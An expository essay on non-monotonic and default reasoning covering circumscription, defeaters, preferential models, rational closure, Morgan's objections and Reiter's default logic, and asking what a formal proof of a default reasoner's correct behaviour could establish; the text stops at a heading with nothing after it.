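# Why default reasoning resists formal proof of good behaviour

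## Monotonic proof, default reasoning, and what a proof of good behaviour would claim

Default reasoning draws conclusions that stand unless there is a reason to give them up. Someone who walks to the baker's on a Monday morning assumes that the shop is open. She hasn't checked, and a "closed" notice on the door would change her mind, but her assumption is reasonable. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning defeasible, while logicians and computer scientists call it non-monotonic. Straßer (2025), in *Nonmonotonic Logic*, finds it in everyday life, medical diagnosis and the interpretation of experiments. Since the late 1970s, researchers in artificial intelligence have built formal systems that carry it out.

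Anyone who relies on such a system would like a proof that it reasons well. This is hard to specify because a correct mathematical proof stays correct whatever anyone learns later, while a default reasoner may have to withdraw its conclusions when it learns something new.

### Why a correct proof needs no rechecking

An inference takes a reasoner from premises, the sentences it starts with, to a conclusion. In *Circumscription* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy describes a proof from a collection of premises A as a sequence of sentences, each of which is a premise, an axiom, or the result of applying a rule of inference to earlier sentences. If A contains "Every shop on Mill Lane pays rent to the parish" and "The baker's is a shop on Mill Lane", then "The baker's pays rent to the parish" follows from those two. Checking this step requires only the two premises and the rule. Adding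 a thousand premises about flour prices and the parish accounts produces a larger collection, B, which still contains the original two, so the proof from A is, word for word, also a proof from B.

Logicians call this property monotonicity. With A ⊢ q as shorthand for "q is derivable from A", it is the condition that

if A ⊢ q and A ⊆ B, then B ⊢ q.

In a monotonic logic, adding premises may add conclusions but never removes any. A model of A is an interpretation that makes every sentence in A true, and A entails q if q is true in all of A's models. Extra premises can only rule models out, so if q was true in all the original models, it is true in those that remain. A valid argument therefore preserves truth, meaning that if its premises are true, its conclusion is too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes truth preservation as the normative standard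 for monotonic logics, and one that default reasoning violates.

Monotonicity means only that nobody can give up q without also giving up something in A. John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* (2008) uses this property to distinguish deductive arguments from the rest. The conclusion q may still be false, since A may contain a falsehood. Monotonicity doesn't prevent contradiction either. If we add "The baker's pays no rent to the parish" to the list, the original proof remains valid, but classical logic now also yields the opposite conclusion and every other sentence. The permanence of proofs is still very valuable. The encyclopedia article *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* attributes to it the growth of mathematics, over thousands of years, into a single body of theorems that follow from a few axioms and that nobody has to withdraw while the axioms stand.

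### The unless-clause

A default is a rule of the form "conclude X unless there is reason to think not-X". Such a rule licenses a conclusion partly on the strength of what is missing. Someone who wants to check the line "the shop is open" has to look at the lines it cites, and must then also make sure that nothing else on the list, or derivable from the list, tells against it. A sentence added at the bottom can spoil a step near the top. (Whether some cleverer arrangement could avoid this is a separate question, for which the stock example is a bird called Tweety.)

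McCarthy put up with such rules because of what he called the qualification problem. To judge when a rowboat will get people across a river, a program needs to know that the oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken and must fit each other. McCarthy observed that anyone can add another requirement, however long the list. He imagines giving the old puzzle of three missionaries, three cannibals and one boat to a man who proposes crossing by a bridge half a mile upstream, since nobody has said there isn't one. When bridges are forbidden, the man suggests a helicopter and then a winged horse, and when he hears the solution, he objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat. A rule without exceptions would have to rule out every such possibility in advance. McCarthy preferred to postulate that a boat will work unless something prevents it, and then to conjecture that the only obstacles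 are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand.

If the "unless" clause means "unless X is in fact false", the rule is empty. As McCarthy remarks, the rule then seems to mean only that a tool is usable for its purpose unless it isn't. So the clause must be about the reasoner's information or its reasoning, and it might mean at least three things.

It might mean that not-X cannot be proved from the premises. In McCarthy's informal account, for example, the boat counts as usable if no lack of oars or other obstacle can be deduced. Raymond Reiter's default logic uses the same reading, since its rules allow a conclusion when it is consistent with everything else the reasoner believes. The condition covers every possible derivation, including ones nobody will ever carry out.

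Or it might mean that the reasoner knows of no reason against X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives Robert Moore's example of a man who infers that he has no sister because he knows of none and would know if he had one. His ignorance supports the conclusion only because of the second premise.

At its weakest, it might mean only that the reasoner has so far found no reason against X. Pollock similarly defines a belief as justified if it is undefeated relative to all the reasoning the thinker has done so far.

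These readings of the clause give different results for the baker's customer. Suppose that weeks ago she read a notice in the window, "Closed on the first Monday of every month". She knows that today is Monday the 5th, but she has not put the facts together. Her premises prove that the shop is shut, so if the clause is about provability, the default never applied. If it is about what she has found so far, she may go on believing that the shop is open until she makes the connection. If it is about what she knows, the answer depends on whether knowing several facts includes knowing what follows from them. Suppose instead that there is no notice, but a neighbour who is usually right tells her that the shop looked dark. This doesn't prove that the shop is shut, so a clause about provability leaves the default in force, while a clause about known reasons blocks it.

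### Two ways to lose a conclusion

The customer may reach the shop and find a card on the door reading "Closed today, family funeral". She drops her belief that the shop is open because she has a new premise. This is retraction on new information. Or she may stop halfway there because she realises that a Monday on the 5th must be the first Monday of the month. This is retraction on further reasoning, since she has only thought longer about what she already knew. Deduction from fixed premises allows neither kind of retraction, because a deductive reasoner that runs for longer adds theorems without withdrawing any.

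Pollock uses the technical names for the two kinds of retraction inconsistently. In his 2008 chapter, he calls retraction on new information "synchronic" and retraction on further reasoning "diachronic". In *Defeasible Reasoning in OSCAR*, a paper on the reasoning program he built, he uses the two words the other way round. The boundary between the two kinds can also blur. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person sees wet streets, infers that it has rained, and then recalls that the street cleaners come today and that the rooftops are dry. Whether that is new information depends on whether everything in memory counts as a premise.

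According to the same article, scholars have mostly studied how new information undoes conclusions. Conclusions that can be undone by further reasoning from the same premises are at least as awkward for anyone who wants a proof. If conclusions change only when premises change, each set of premises has a definite set of conclusions for a theorem to describe. If further reasoning can also undo a conclusion, the theorem has to specify the stage of reasoning to which it applies.

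Pollock uses the term "defeater" for a consideration that can force a retraction. The funeral card is a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe that the shop is closed. Suppose the customer learns instead that the leaflet from which she got the opening hours is the previous owner's. This removes her reason to think the shop is open without giving her a reason to think it is closed. Pollock calls this an undercutting defeater, and a default whose clause mentions only reasons to think not-X does not cover it. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If the funeral card turns out to be last month's, the original conclusion is restored. When two equally good reasons conflict, as when one reliable friend reports rain and another reports none, Pollock holds that one should believe neither.

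This vocabulary comes from philosophy and the formal systems from computer science, and the two developed largely separately. Aristotle already recognised generalisations that hold only for the most part. H. L. A. Hart introduced the word "defeasible" to legal philosophy in the late 1940s, for claims such as the existence of a contract, which special circumstances can defeat even when the case meets the standard definition. Roderick Chisholm brought the word into epistemology in 1957, and Pollock developed a theory of reasons and defeaters from 1967 on. In artificial intelligence, Marvin Minsky's *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* argued in the 1970s that traditional logic suits realistic problems poorly because it is bad at representing approximate solutions. Three non-monotonic systems then appeared around 1980. McCarthy proposed circumscription. Reiter (1979) presented default logic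 in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* and regarded default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or reject. McDermott and Doyle, in *Non-Monotonic Logic I*, wanted a logic for processes that must make predictions and then revise them. Pollock, who had a stake in the philosophical work, thought the computer scientists had rediscovered defeasibility without reading the philosophers, and that their theories were mathematically sophisticated but epistemologically naïve.

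### What a proof about a default reasoner could establish

It is possible to prove lasting results about a reasoner that keeps changing its mind. McCarthy's paper contains both inferences that can be withdrawn and a permanent theorem about such inferences. From the premises that A, B and C are blocks, circumscription yields the conclusion that they are the only blocks, but that conclusion no longer follows once we add the premise that D is a block. McCarthy also proves that whatever one infers by circumscribing a predicate is true in all minimal models of the premises, meaning those in which as few things as possible satisfy the predicate. If the result failed in some minimal model, one could construct a smaller model, contradicting the first model's minimality. The theorem covers every set of premises, so adding the premise about D changes what the reasoner can infer but not the theorem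 or the premises of its proof. McDermott and Doyle likewise prove that their predicate calculus is complete and that their sentential calculus is decidable, which means that a mechanical procedure can always determine whether a formula follows in the sentential calculus.

The difficulty is in what such a proof can establish. Suppose the customer uses a small program to find out whether the shop is open. The program receives a list of the notices in the shop window, and its only rule is to report that the shop is open unless a notice says otherwise.

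She might first ask for conformity to the rules, meaning that the program outputs exactly what its rule prescribes. If "says otherwise" means "contains the word *closed*", this is easy to prove because the list of notices is finite. The program examines each notice in turn, and an induction on the length of the list proves conformity. If the clause were instead "unless closure is provable from everything anyone has written down about the town", there might be no program that could conform to it. This difficulty becomes acute in Reiter's default logic.

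A program can follow its default rule exactly and still draw foolish conclusions. A notice that reads "Closed for lunch, 1 to 2" makes the program report the shop shut at nine in the morning, and so does "The chemist's next door has closed". The designer did not intend either result. Proving that the program matches the designer's intent would require a statement of that intent that is as exact as the rule and independent of it, and usually nobody has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Wolfgang Spohn's complaint that Pollock's theory ultimately has no standard except intuitions about how a reasonable person would respond to particular cases, and adds that default logic is open to the same complaint. Pollock would not have denied much of this. He defended his 1995 rules by saying that they seem correct wherever "it is intuitively clear what the right answer is". His 1986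 rules had also done well on the simpler cases, but they failed on a case he thought of later, in which a newspaper describes a lottery and one should obviously believe the description. Working through cases is a sensible way to design a reasoner, but it gives no assurance about cases that nobody has thought of yet.

The program can follow its rule, do just what its designer meant, and still be wrong, as when the baker oversleeps and posts no notice. A default can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so a proof of accuracy needs premises about the shop. Suppose the shop ought to be open on 300 days but is closed on 20 of them, and the baker posts a notice on 18 of those 20 and on no other days. The shop is then open on 280 of the 282 days without a notice, so a report of "open" is right about 99.3 per cent of the time. If the baker sells the business to someone who never posts notices,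 the theorem remains true but no longer applies to the shop. McCarthy doubted that such figures were available in the cases that interested him. The situation in the cannibal puzzle has no probability that one could take seriously, and people settle on the normal interpretation before they think of bridges or sea monsters. He says his own conclusion about the boat is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account.

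Finally, the customer might ask for persistence: a conclusion survives a stated class of additions to the premises. This gives back a part of what monotonicity gave whole. The program's report of "open" survives any number of notices about lost cats and church concerts, so long as none contains the word "closed", and the proof takes a line. For logics in general, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out graded versions. With Σ |~ ψ for "ψ follows by default from Σ", one of them, Cautious Monotony, is the condition that

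if Σ |~ ψ and Σ |~ φ, then Σ ∪ {φ} |~ ψ.

A reasoner should not lose any conclusions when it learns something it had already concluded. If the customer expects the shop to be open and to have fresh rolls, learning that there are fresh rolls should not make her doubt that the shop is open. Rational Monotony makes the stronger demand that conclusions survive learning anything the reasoner had not concluded was false. Undercutting defeaters show why this is controversial. If the customer's only evidence that the shop is open is a leaflet, and she has no opinion on whether the leaflet is out of date, Rational Monotony requires her to go on believing that the shop is open even after she learns that the leaflet is out of date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection to an analogous principle in belief revision theory.

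*Restricted Monotonicity* argues for a more local form of monotonicity. When extra assumptions only narrow the class of situations that a formal description covers, a satisfactory description should keep all its conclusions, and its author should verify that it does. The value of such a theorem depends on the choice of class. It is easy to prove that news about lost cats doesn't change the conclusion, but the customer is more likely to worry about the card on the door, in which case the conclusion should be withdrawn.

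## Tweety the bird: why default conclusions cannot be monotonic

Birds fly and Tweety is a bird, so presumably Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we have to withdraw that conclusion. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor pointed out in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990) that learning this gives us no reason to doubt that most birds fly, that penguins are birds that don't fly, or that Tweety is a bird. In a monotonic logic, we could not withdraw a conclusion while keeping all its premises.

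A three-line argument shows that a monotonic logic could reach the conclusion about Tweety only by giving up a property no one would want to lose. Take an inference relation that is monotonic, keeps its premises (every premise is also a conclusion), is closed under classical consequence (whatever its conclusions entail is also a conclusion), and never draws a contradiction from consistent premises. Suppose it yields q from premises A, although A does not entail q.

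1. Since A does not entail q, the premises A and not-q are consistent together.
2. From A and not-q the relation yields q, because it is monotonic, and not-q, because it keeps its premises.
3. By closure it then yields "q and not-q", a contradiction from consistent premises.

So there is no such q, and the relation yields only what classical deduction yields. The argument works even if Tweety isn't a penguin. If q is "Tweety flies", the troublesome extra premise is that Tweety doesn't fly.

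These properties can't all hold, and the alternatives to giving up monotonicity are poor. If the relation didn't keep its premises, the reasoner would go on concluding that Tweety flies even after someone told it that she doesn't. If it tolerated contradictions, a single flightless bird would make it conclude every sentence in the language. Without closure, it could conclude both "Tweety flies" and "Tweety doesn't fly", so nobody could use its conclusions to decide whether she flies. The ban on contradictions has one respectable exception. Kraus and colleagues allow a reasoner to dismiss a consistent premise, such as their example "I am the Queen of England", as not worth considering, and to conclude anything from it. But flightless birds are too common to dismiss in this way.

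Giving up monotonicity also means giving up some familiar forms of argument. One is contraposition, which turns "if A, normally B" into "if not B, normally not A". Applied to "birds normally fly", it gives "things that don't fly normally aren't birds". Whatever isn't a bird isn't a penguin, so things that don't fly normally aren't penguins, and contraposing again gives "penguins normally fly". Kraus and colleagues use these steps to prove that contraposition restores monotonicity. They show that unrestricted chaining (penguins are birds, birds fly, so penguins fly) restores it too.

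### Listing the exceptions

"Birds fly" is false, and it is hard to turn it into a true rule from which we could reason deductively. "Every bird that is not a penguin, an ostrich or a kiwi flies" is still false, because newly hatched chicks and birds with broken wings can't fly. McCarthy met the same qualification problem with his rowboat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on defeasible reasoning adds that, besides the list of exceptions being long, we know there are exceptions nobody has yet come across, and some that we may not be able to imagine.

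Suppose someone does finish the list of exceptions, and it has forty entries. The rule is now true, and a deductive reasoner who learns that Tweety is a bird can conclude that Tweety flies or is a penguin or is an ostrich, and so on. To conclude that Tweety flies, the reasoner needs forty more premises, one to rule out each exception, and it has none of them. If it then learns that Tweety is a penguin, it has nothing to retract, but only because it never concluded that Tweety flies. The reasoner could assume that Tweety is not a penguin, since nothing suggests that she is, and do the same for the other thirty-nine exceptions. But each of those assumptions is itself a default, so the reasoner would now rely on forty defaults instead of one.

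Users of McCarthy's circumscription shorten the list of exceptions to a single word and write "every bird that is not abnormal flies". A classical logician can accept that sentence and never have to retract it. But concluding that Tweety flies also requires the premise that she is not abnormal. Circumscription supplies this premise by assuming that as few things are abnormal as the facts allow, and that assumption makes the reasoning non-monotonic.

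### A thousand birds

Probabilities make the same point with numbers. An aviary holds 1,000 birds, of which 50 are flightless penguins and the other 950 all fly. A visitor picks one at random and calls it Tweety. Then

P(Tweety flies | Tweety is a bird) = 950/1,000 = 0.95,

P(Tweety flies | Tweety is a bird and a penguin) = 0/50 = 0.

Learning that Tweety is a penguin changes which figure the visitor should use, but it doesn't change either figure. The statement that 95 per cent of the birds in the aviary fly follows deductively from the count, so nobody will have to withdraw it as long as the count is correct, but it isn't a statement about Tweety.

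In this example, never withdrawing a conclusion also makes a reasoner less accurate. Suppose that every cage has a label naming the bird's species. A reasoner that concludes "flies" from "bird" and never withdraws it is right about 950 birds and wrong about the 50 labelled "penguin". A reasoner that knows penguins don't fly, and withdraws the conclusion when it reads the label, is right about all 1,000. Proving that a reasoner keeps its conclusion whatever information is added would therefore prove that it ignores the labels.

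### What takes monotonicity's place

Saying that a relation is not monotonic says very little about it. A reasoner that changed its mind at random would qualify. So logicians looked for weaker guarantees that a sensible default reasoner could still meet. One is Cautious Monotony. Its companion, Cut, works in the other direction and stops a reasoner from gaining conclusions when it learns something it had already concluded:

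if Σ |~ φ and Σ ∪ {φ} |~ ψ, then Σ |~ ψ.

Kraus and colleagues illustrate Cut with a racehorse called Fireball. If you expect rain tonight, and expect Fireball to win if it rains, you should expect Fireball to win. Together, Cut and Cautious Monotonicity let a reasoner store its conclusions and use them as premises without changing what else it can conclude.

This is more than a high probability can guarantee. Suppose our reasoner concludes whatever has a probability of at least 95 per cent given its premises, and that the keeper has put leg rings on 950 of the 1,000 birds, including all 50 penguins. From "Tweety is a bird" the reasoner concludes that she flies and that she has a ring. Then it learns that she does have a ring. Only 900 of the 950 ringed birds fly, which is 94.7 per cent, so the reasoner has to stop concluding that Tweety flies because it has learned something it expected.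 (Nor can it conclude that she both flies and has a ring, which is true of only 900 birds in 1,000. The lottery paradox comes from the same arithmetic.)

The central system in the 1990 paper has six rules. Every premise is a conclusion of itself, logically equivalent premises have the same conclusions, and whatever a conclusion entails is also a conclusion. Two conclusions from the same premise can be joined with "and". If a conclusion follows from each of two premises, it follows from "one or the other". The sixth rule is Cautious Monotony, and Cut follows from the six. These rules are enough to handle Tweety. Penguins are normally birds and normally don't fly, so by Cautious Monotony penguins that are birds normally don't fly. Deriving the opposite from "birds fly" would require full monotonicity. The more specific default therefore takes precedence without a special rule to prefer it.

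A reasoner that obeys these rules can be described by what logicians call a preferential model, a set of possible states of affairs in which some are more normal than others. A conclusion follows by default from a premise if it is true in all the most normal states in which the premise is true. Suppose a model has two states. In one, Tweety is a bird that flies and is not a penguin. In the other, which is less normal, she is a flightless penguin. Given "Tweety is a bird", both states are possible, so we conclude from the more normal one that Tweety flies. Given "Tweety is a penguin", only the second state is left, so we conclude that she doesn't. Extra premises rule out states in classical logic too, but a classical conclusion must be true in every state where the original premises are true, so it still holds in the states that remain. A default conclusion only has to be true in the most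 normal of those states, and a new premise may rule them out.

Kraus and colleagues proved that every preferential model gives a relation that obeys the six rules, and that every such relation comes from some preferential model. (Infinite models must also meet a technical condition: whenever a premise is true in some state, either that state or a more normal one is among the most normal states where the premise is true.) Because of this representation theorem, anyone who builds a reasoner that works from the most normal states can be sure it obeys Cautious Monotony without testing any cases. But the theorem covers every ordering of states, including silly ones. If we swap the two states, so that flightless penguins are the normal birds, the reasoner concludes from "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety can't fly, and it still obeys all six rules.

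Reasoning with probabilities very close to 1 gives the same rules. In Ernest Adams's logic of conditionals, a conclusion follows if making the premises and defaults probable enough brings its probability as close to 1 as one likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the match with real defaults a problem, since the probability that an arbitrary bird flies is nowhere near that high, and compares the idealisation to a frictionless plane.

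In *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (1992), Lehmann and Magidor asked which further defaults follow from a given set of defaults. One answer is whatever the six rules can derive. Under this answer, monotonicity returns at a higher level, because adding defaults to the set never removes a derived default. For example, "penguins that are birds normally don't fly" has an ordinary proof from "penguins are birds" and "penguins don't fly", and the proof stays valid whatever defaults are added later. Checking whether a default follows from a finite set is, in the worst case, about as hard as checking whether a propositional formula is valid.

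The six rules derive too little. They do not take us from "birds fly" to "green birds fly", because in some orderings green birds are exceptional. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who concludes that Tweety flies because she is a bird can no longer conclude this after learning that Nemo is a whale. Rational Monotony restores such conclusions. Being a bird gives no reason to conclude that Tweety isn't green, so the rule lets us infer that green birds fly. Lehmann and Magidor argue that any reasonable account of what a set of defaults entails should satisfy Rational Monotony, and they prove that the relations satisfying both it and the six rules are those that come from models in which every state has a rank. Their preferred construction, rational closure, in effect gives each state the most normal rank that the defaults allow. Unlike derivation by the six rules,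 rational closure is not monotonic in the set of defaults. If we add the default "green birds don't fly", we lose the conclusion "green birds fly".

Rational Monotony is also open to doubt. Undercutting defeaters are one reason, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker found another, which Strasser and Antonelli (2024) explain in *Robert Stalnaker’s Counter-Example to Rational Monotony*. Suppose you believe that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. You then learn that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots. You could have been wrong about either of them, so you no longer have a view on either one's nationality, but you still believe that Satie is French. You also no longer rule out that Verdi and Satie are compatriots, since Verdi may be French. Rational Monotony now requires that, if you learn that Verdi and Satie are compatriots, you go on believing that Satie is French. But all three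 composers would then have the same nationality, and it could be Italian, so you should no longer conclude that Satie is French.

The example is less decisive than it looks. If all three composers are French, you were wrong only about Verdi, but if all three are Italian, you were wrong about both Bizet and Satie. A reasoner who counts mistakes will prefer the first possibility, keep the belief that Satie is French, and satisfy Rational Monotony. Stalnaker's verdict is right for a reasoner who sees no way to weigh one mistake about Verdi against two about Bizet and Satie. Both reasoners seem sensible, and the choice between them depends on what one knows about the sources of the original beliefs. Lehmann and Magidor doubt that any single answer to their question suits everyone in every situation.

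### Do penguins have wings?

Even a reasoner that satisfies all these conditions may draw the wrong conclusions, or fail to draw the right ones. If we add "birds have wings" to the defaults about flying, rational closure fails to conclude that penguins have wings, even though penguins are birds and we have given it no reason to think they lack wings. It already ranks penguins as abnormal birds because they don't fly, and it treats a flightless penguin without wings as no less normal than one with them. Researchers call this the drowning problem, because an exception to one default about birds "drowns" all the others, so that they no longer apply to penguins.

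This behaviour is sometimes right. Suppose that the extra default is "birds have strong forelimb muscles". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that here the reasoner should not draw the conclusion, since a bird that can't fly may well lack the muscles for flying, and it reports a growing consensus that the drowning problem should not be "solved". The two cases differ only in the words after "birds have", so a procedure based only on the form of the defaults must treat them alike and will get one of them wrong. According to the encyclopedia's article on non-monotonic logic, Robert Koons proposes to separate such cases by causal relations, while Pelletier and Elio appeal to the explanations people have for an exception. Under either proposal, the reasoner needs to know something about birds that the defaults leave out.

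Attempts at a general fix have also had drawbacks. Exceptional individuals keep their other typical properties under Geffner and Pearl's conditional entailment, and under a method that selects the probability function with maximum entropy. Suppose that Swedes are normally fair, that Swedes are normally tall, and that Jon is a short Swede. Under both methods, it follows that Jon is fair. But if we replace the two defaults with the logically equivalent single default "Swedes are normally tall and fair", the conclusion no longer follows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every attempt to solve the problem sacrifices the combination of Cut and Cautious Monotony. A proof of Cautious Monotony is useful, but it doesn't show that a system reaches the conclusions its designer intended. A designer who wants the system to conclude that penguins have wings may have to give up a provable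 property to get that answer.

### Morgan's case against non-monotonic logic

Some philosophers think that non-monotonic logic rests on a mistake. In 1980 David Israel accused its defenders of confusing rules of logic with rules for forming beliefs. Our beliefs can change, he argued, without any change in what follows from what. Morgan (2000), in *The Nature of Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, went further and offered four proofs that a rational non-monotonic logic is impossible. He had no objection to how people reason about Tweety, but he denied that their logic changes when they do.

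Morgan's simplest proof starts from an ordering of a rational person's beliefs, in which Γ ≤ Δ means that the sentences in Γ are jointly no more acceptable than those in Δ. Adding claims to a theory never makes it more acceptable. Morgan lets anyone choose which orderings count as rational, and requires that q follow from Γ exactly when Γ ≤ {q} in every chosen ordering. If q follows from Γ, then in each of these orderings Γ with extra premises is no more acceptable than Γ, and Γ is no more acceptable than q. So q still follows when the premises are added, which means that consequence is monotonic.

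The weak point is the requirement that a conclusion be at least as acceptable as its premises. In the aviary, "Tweety is a bird" is certain and "Tweety flies" has a probability of 0.95, so the inference fails the requirement even without considering whether Tweety is a penguin, and defenders of defaults never claimed otherwise. Morgan answers that a logic without the requirement will sanction inferences that some rational people reject, and his proof about conditional belief strengthens that answer. In that proof, he considers how strongly a rational person believes q given Γ, and he assumes that a rational state of belief remains rational when one supposes something further. It is rational to believe that Tweety flies, given that she is a bird. It is just as rational to suppose that she is a penguin, and under that supposition her being a bird no longer supports the conclusion that she flies.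 So if "follows from" means that the premises support the conclusion in every rational state of belief, "Tweety flies" does not follow from "Tweety is a bird".

That seems right, but it is less damaging than it sounds. It means a default conclusion follows only relative to a particular body of background belief. Preferential models already work this way, since each ordering of states has its own consequence relation. Morgan's proof rules out a default logic that is valid for every rational thinker, whatever their background beliefs.

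His other two proofs concern conditionals. One shows that no "if B then q" in the language can always be exactly as credible as q is given B, unless learning B never lowers the probability of anything. The other assumes a logic in which premises count as conclusions and conclusions can be used to derive further ones. It also assumes that "if B then q" follows from Γ exactly when q follows from Γ and B together. Suppose "Tweety flies" follows from Γ. It also follows from Γ, "Tweety flies" and "Tweety is a penguin", because it is one of those premises. So "if Tweety is a penguin, she flies" follows from Γ and "Tweety flies", and therefore from Γ alone. But then "Tweety flies" follows from Γ and "Tweety is a penguin", and the logic is monotonic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a default logic should not contain such a conditional, because Γ may hold information that overrides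 what normally happens when B is true. This is a good reply to the proofs about conditionals, but the encyclopedia offers it as a reply to all four, and the two proofs about belief don't mention conditionals.

Morgan proposes an alternative to a new logic, in which people deduce their conclusions classically from a picture of the world and change the picture when they learn something. In his example, the reasoner has a list of background hypotheses in order of preference: animals that are birds and penguins don't fly, animals that are birds do, and animals don't. It goes down the list and adds each hypothesis to its premises unless that would make them inconsistent. If it knows only that Tweety is an animal, it deduces that she doesn't fly. If it also knows that she is a bird, it leaves out the hypothesis that animals don't fly and deduces that she flies. If it knows that she is a penguin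 as well, it leaves out the hypothesis that birds fly and deduces that she doesn't.

If Morgan is right, part of proving good behaviour is easy. Each step from the expanded premises to the conclusion is a classical deduction that anyone can check and nobody will have to withdraw. All the risk is in the choice of hypotheses, which logic cannot guarantee. Morgan insists that when researchers claim one way of revising the picture leads to correct conclusions more often than another, they are making an empirical claim, which they should state openly and test. A proof of accuracy needs such claims as premises. Even knowing exactly how many birds fly would not settle what to conclude. If a correct "yes" to "Does Tweety fly?" wins $10,000 and nothing else wins or costs anything, Morgan says that one should answer "yes". If a wrong "yes" costs $10,000 and nothing else matters, one should answer "no"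 on the same evidence.

The conclusions can still be withdrawn. The reasoner with the list changes its conclusion about Tweety twice, and calling this a change of premises doesn't help someone who acted on the earlier answer. We can also still prove things about the reasoner as a whole. For any fixed list, if the expanded premises entail φ, then adding φ to the original premises and going down the list again gives exactly the same conclusions. Every hypothesis that went in before still goes in, because it belonged to a consistent set that already entailed φ, and every hypothesis that stayed out is still inconsistent with what came before it. So Morgan's own scheme satisfies Cut and Cautious Monotony, whether or not anyone calls it a logic.

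The scheme depends on testing whether each hypothesis is consistent with the premises so far. Morgan concedes that this may be computationally problematic, especially in a language with quantifiers such as "every" and "some", and he suggests stopping the search when resources run out. Reiter's default logic also relies on a consistency test, which is an obstacle to proving even that the reasoner follows its own rules.

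## Reiter's default logic: conclusions that no finite proof can certify

Reiter wrote the consistency test into the rule itself. A default in his logic has a prerequisite, which the reasoner must already believe, a justification, which must be consistent with everything it believes, and a conclusion, which it then adds to its beliefs. For Tweety, the rule is

bird(Tweety) : flies(Tweety) / flies(Tweety),

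with the justification after the colon and the conclusion after the slash. If the reasoner believes that Tweety is a bird, and nothing it believes entails that she doesn't fly, it concludes that she flies. Here the justification and the conclusion are the same sentence, but Reiter allows them to differ. He also allows rules without a prerequisite, which begin with the colon.

A default theory consists of a set W of facts and a set D of defaults. Reiter uses the term "extension" for a set of beliefs that one could reasonably hold given the theory. An extension is stable, and is reached by applying every default that it does not itself block.

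### Guess, then check

To test whether a set of sentences E is an extension, we start from the facts and build up in stages. With Th(S) for everything that follows classically from S, the stages are

E₀ = W,

Eᵢ₊₁ = Th(Eᵢ), plus the conclusion of every default in D whose prerequisite is in Eᵢ and whose justification is consistent with E.

E is an extension if it contains exactly the sentences that appear at some stage. But every stage refers to E, the finished set, which we don't have yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the definition therefore gives no way to construct an extension. One has to guess E and then check the guess.

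Suppose the facts are that Tweety is a bird and that penguins don't fly, and the only default is the one above. If we guess that E contains only the consequences of the facts, then "Tweety flies" is consistent with E, so the default applies and the stages produce "Tweety flies", which is not in E. If we guess that E also contains "Tweety doesn't fly", the default can't apply, and the stages produce only the consequences of the facts, which don't include "Tweety doesn't fly". The correct guess, which is the theory's only extension, consists of the facts, "Tweety flies" and whatever follows from these. If we add the fact that Tweety is a penguin, "Tweety doesn't fly" follows from the facts alone, and the only extension contains that sentence instead.

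An equivalent definition of an extension makes the circularity explicit. For any set S, let Γ(S) be the smallest set that contains W, all its own classical consequences, and the conclusion of each default whose prerequisite is in Γ(S) and whose justification is consistent with S. An extension is a fixed point of Γ, a set E with Γ(E) = E. Andersen and Rendsvig, in *Believing in Default Rules*, describe such fixed points as equilibria of an ideal reasoner.

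The word "smallest" rules out beliefs that support only each other. Suppose there are no facts, and the defaults are "if Ann is going, presume that Bob is" and "if Bob is going, presume that Ann is". Believing that both are going would satisfy both rules, but the stages never add either belief, because each rule can be applied only after the other.

### Two extensions, or none

In the Nixon diamond example, we know that Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican. One default lets us presume that a Quaker is a pacifist, and another that a Republican isn't. If we guess that Nixon is a pacifist, the Quaker default applies and the Republican default can't, so the guess passes the check. The opposite guess passes too, so the theory has two extensions.

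A credulous reasoner accepts whatever belongs to at least one extension, while a sceptical reasoner accepts only what belongs to all of them. The credulous reasoner therefore accepts that Nixon is a pacifist and also that he isn't, while the sceptical reasoner concludes nothing about his pacifism. The credulous reasoner can't reason from its conclusions taken together, but they show which positions a reasonable person could take, and someone who has to act can choose among them on other grounds.

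Even a sceptical reasoner, which accepts only what is in every extension, can accept a conclusion whose supporting arguments conflict. Suppose that Quakers tend to be doves, Republicans tend to be hawks, and both doves and hawks tend to be politically active. Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, so "Nixon is politically active" is in both extensions, although each reaches it through a claim that the other rejects. The encyclopedia reports the philosopher John Horty's view that one should accept such a conclusion when the value of drawing conclusions outweighs the harm from errors, and avoid it when errors do serious harm. The definition of an extension leaves this choice to the designer.

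Some theories have no extension. One example is the theory with the single default ": A / not-A", by which the reasoner concludes not-A if A is consistent with its beliefs. A candidate extension E can't omit not-A, because the default would then apply and add it. E can't contain not-A either, because the default would then be blocked and nothing else supports not-A.

Ordinary-looking rules can fail in the same way. Suppose Ann comes to dinner unless Bea comes, Bea comes unless Cal comes, and Cal comes unless Ann comes. We can write Ann's rule as ": Ann comes and Bea doesn't / Ann comes", and the other two similarly. If we guess that only Ann comes, Bea's rule applies, because nothing suggests that Cal is coming, and it adds Bea. If we guess that Ann and Bea come, Ann's rule no longer applies and nothing supports her coming. The other guesses with one or two guests fail for the same reasons.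 If we guess that everyone comes, no rule applies, and if we assume nothing about who comes, all three do.

When a default theory has no extensions, a credulous reasoner concludes nothing, because a credulous conclusion must belong to at least one extension. A sceptical reasoner accepts whatever belongs to all extensions, which, if we take the definition literally, includes every sentence in the language when there are none.

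### Checking a single step

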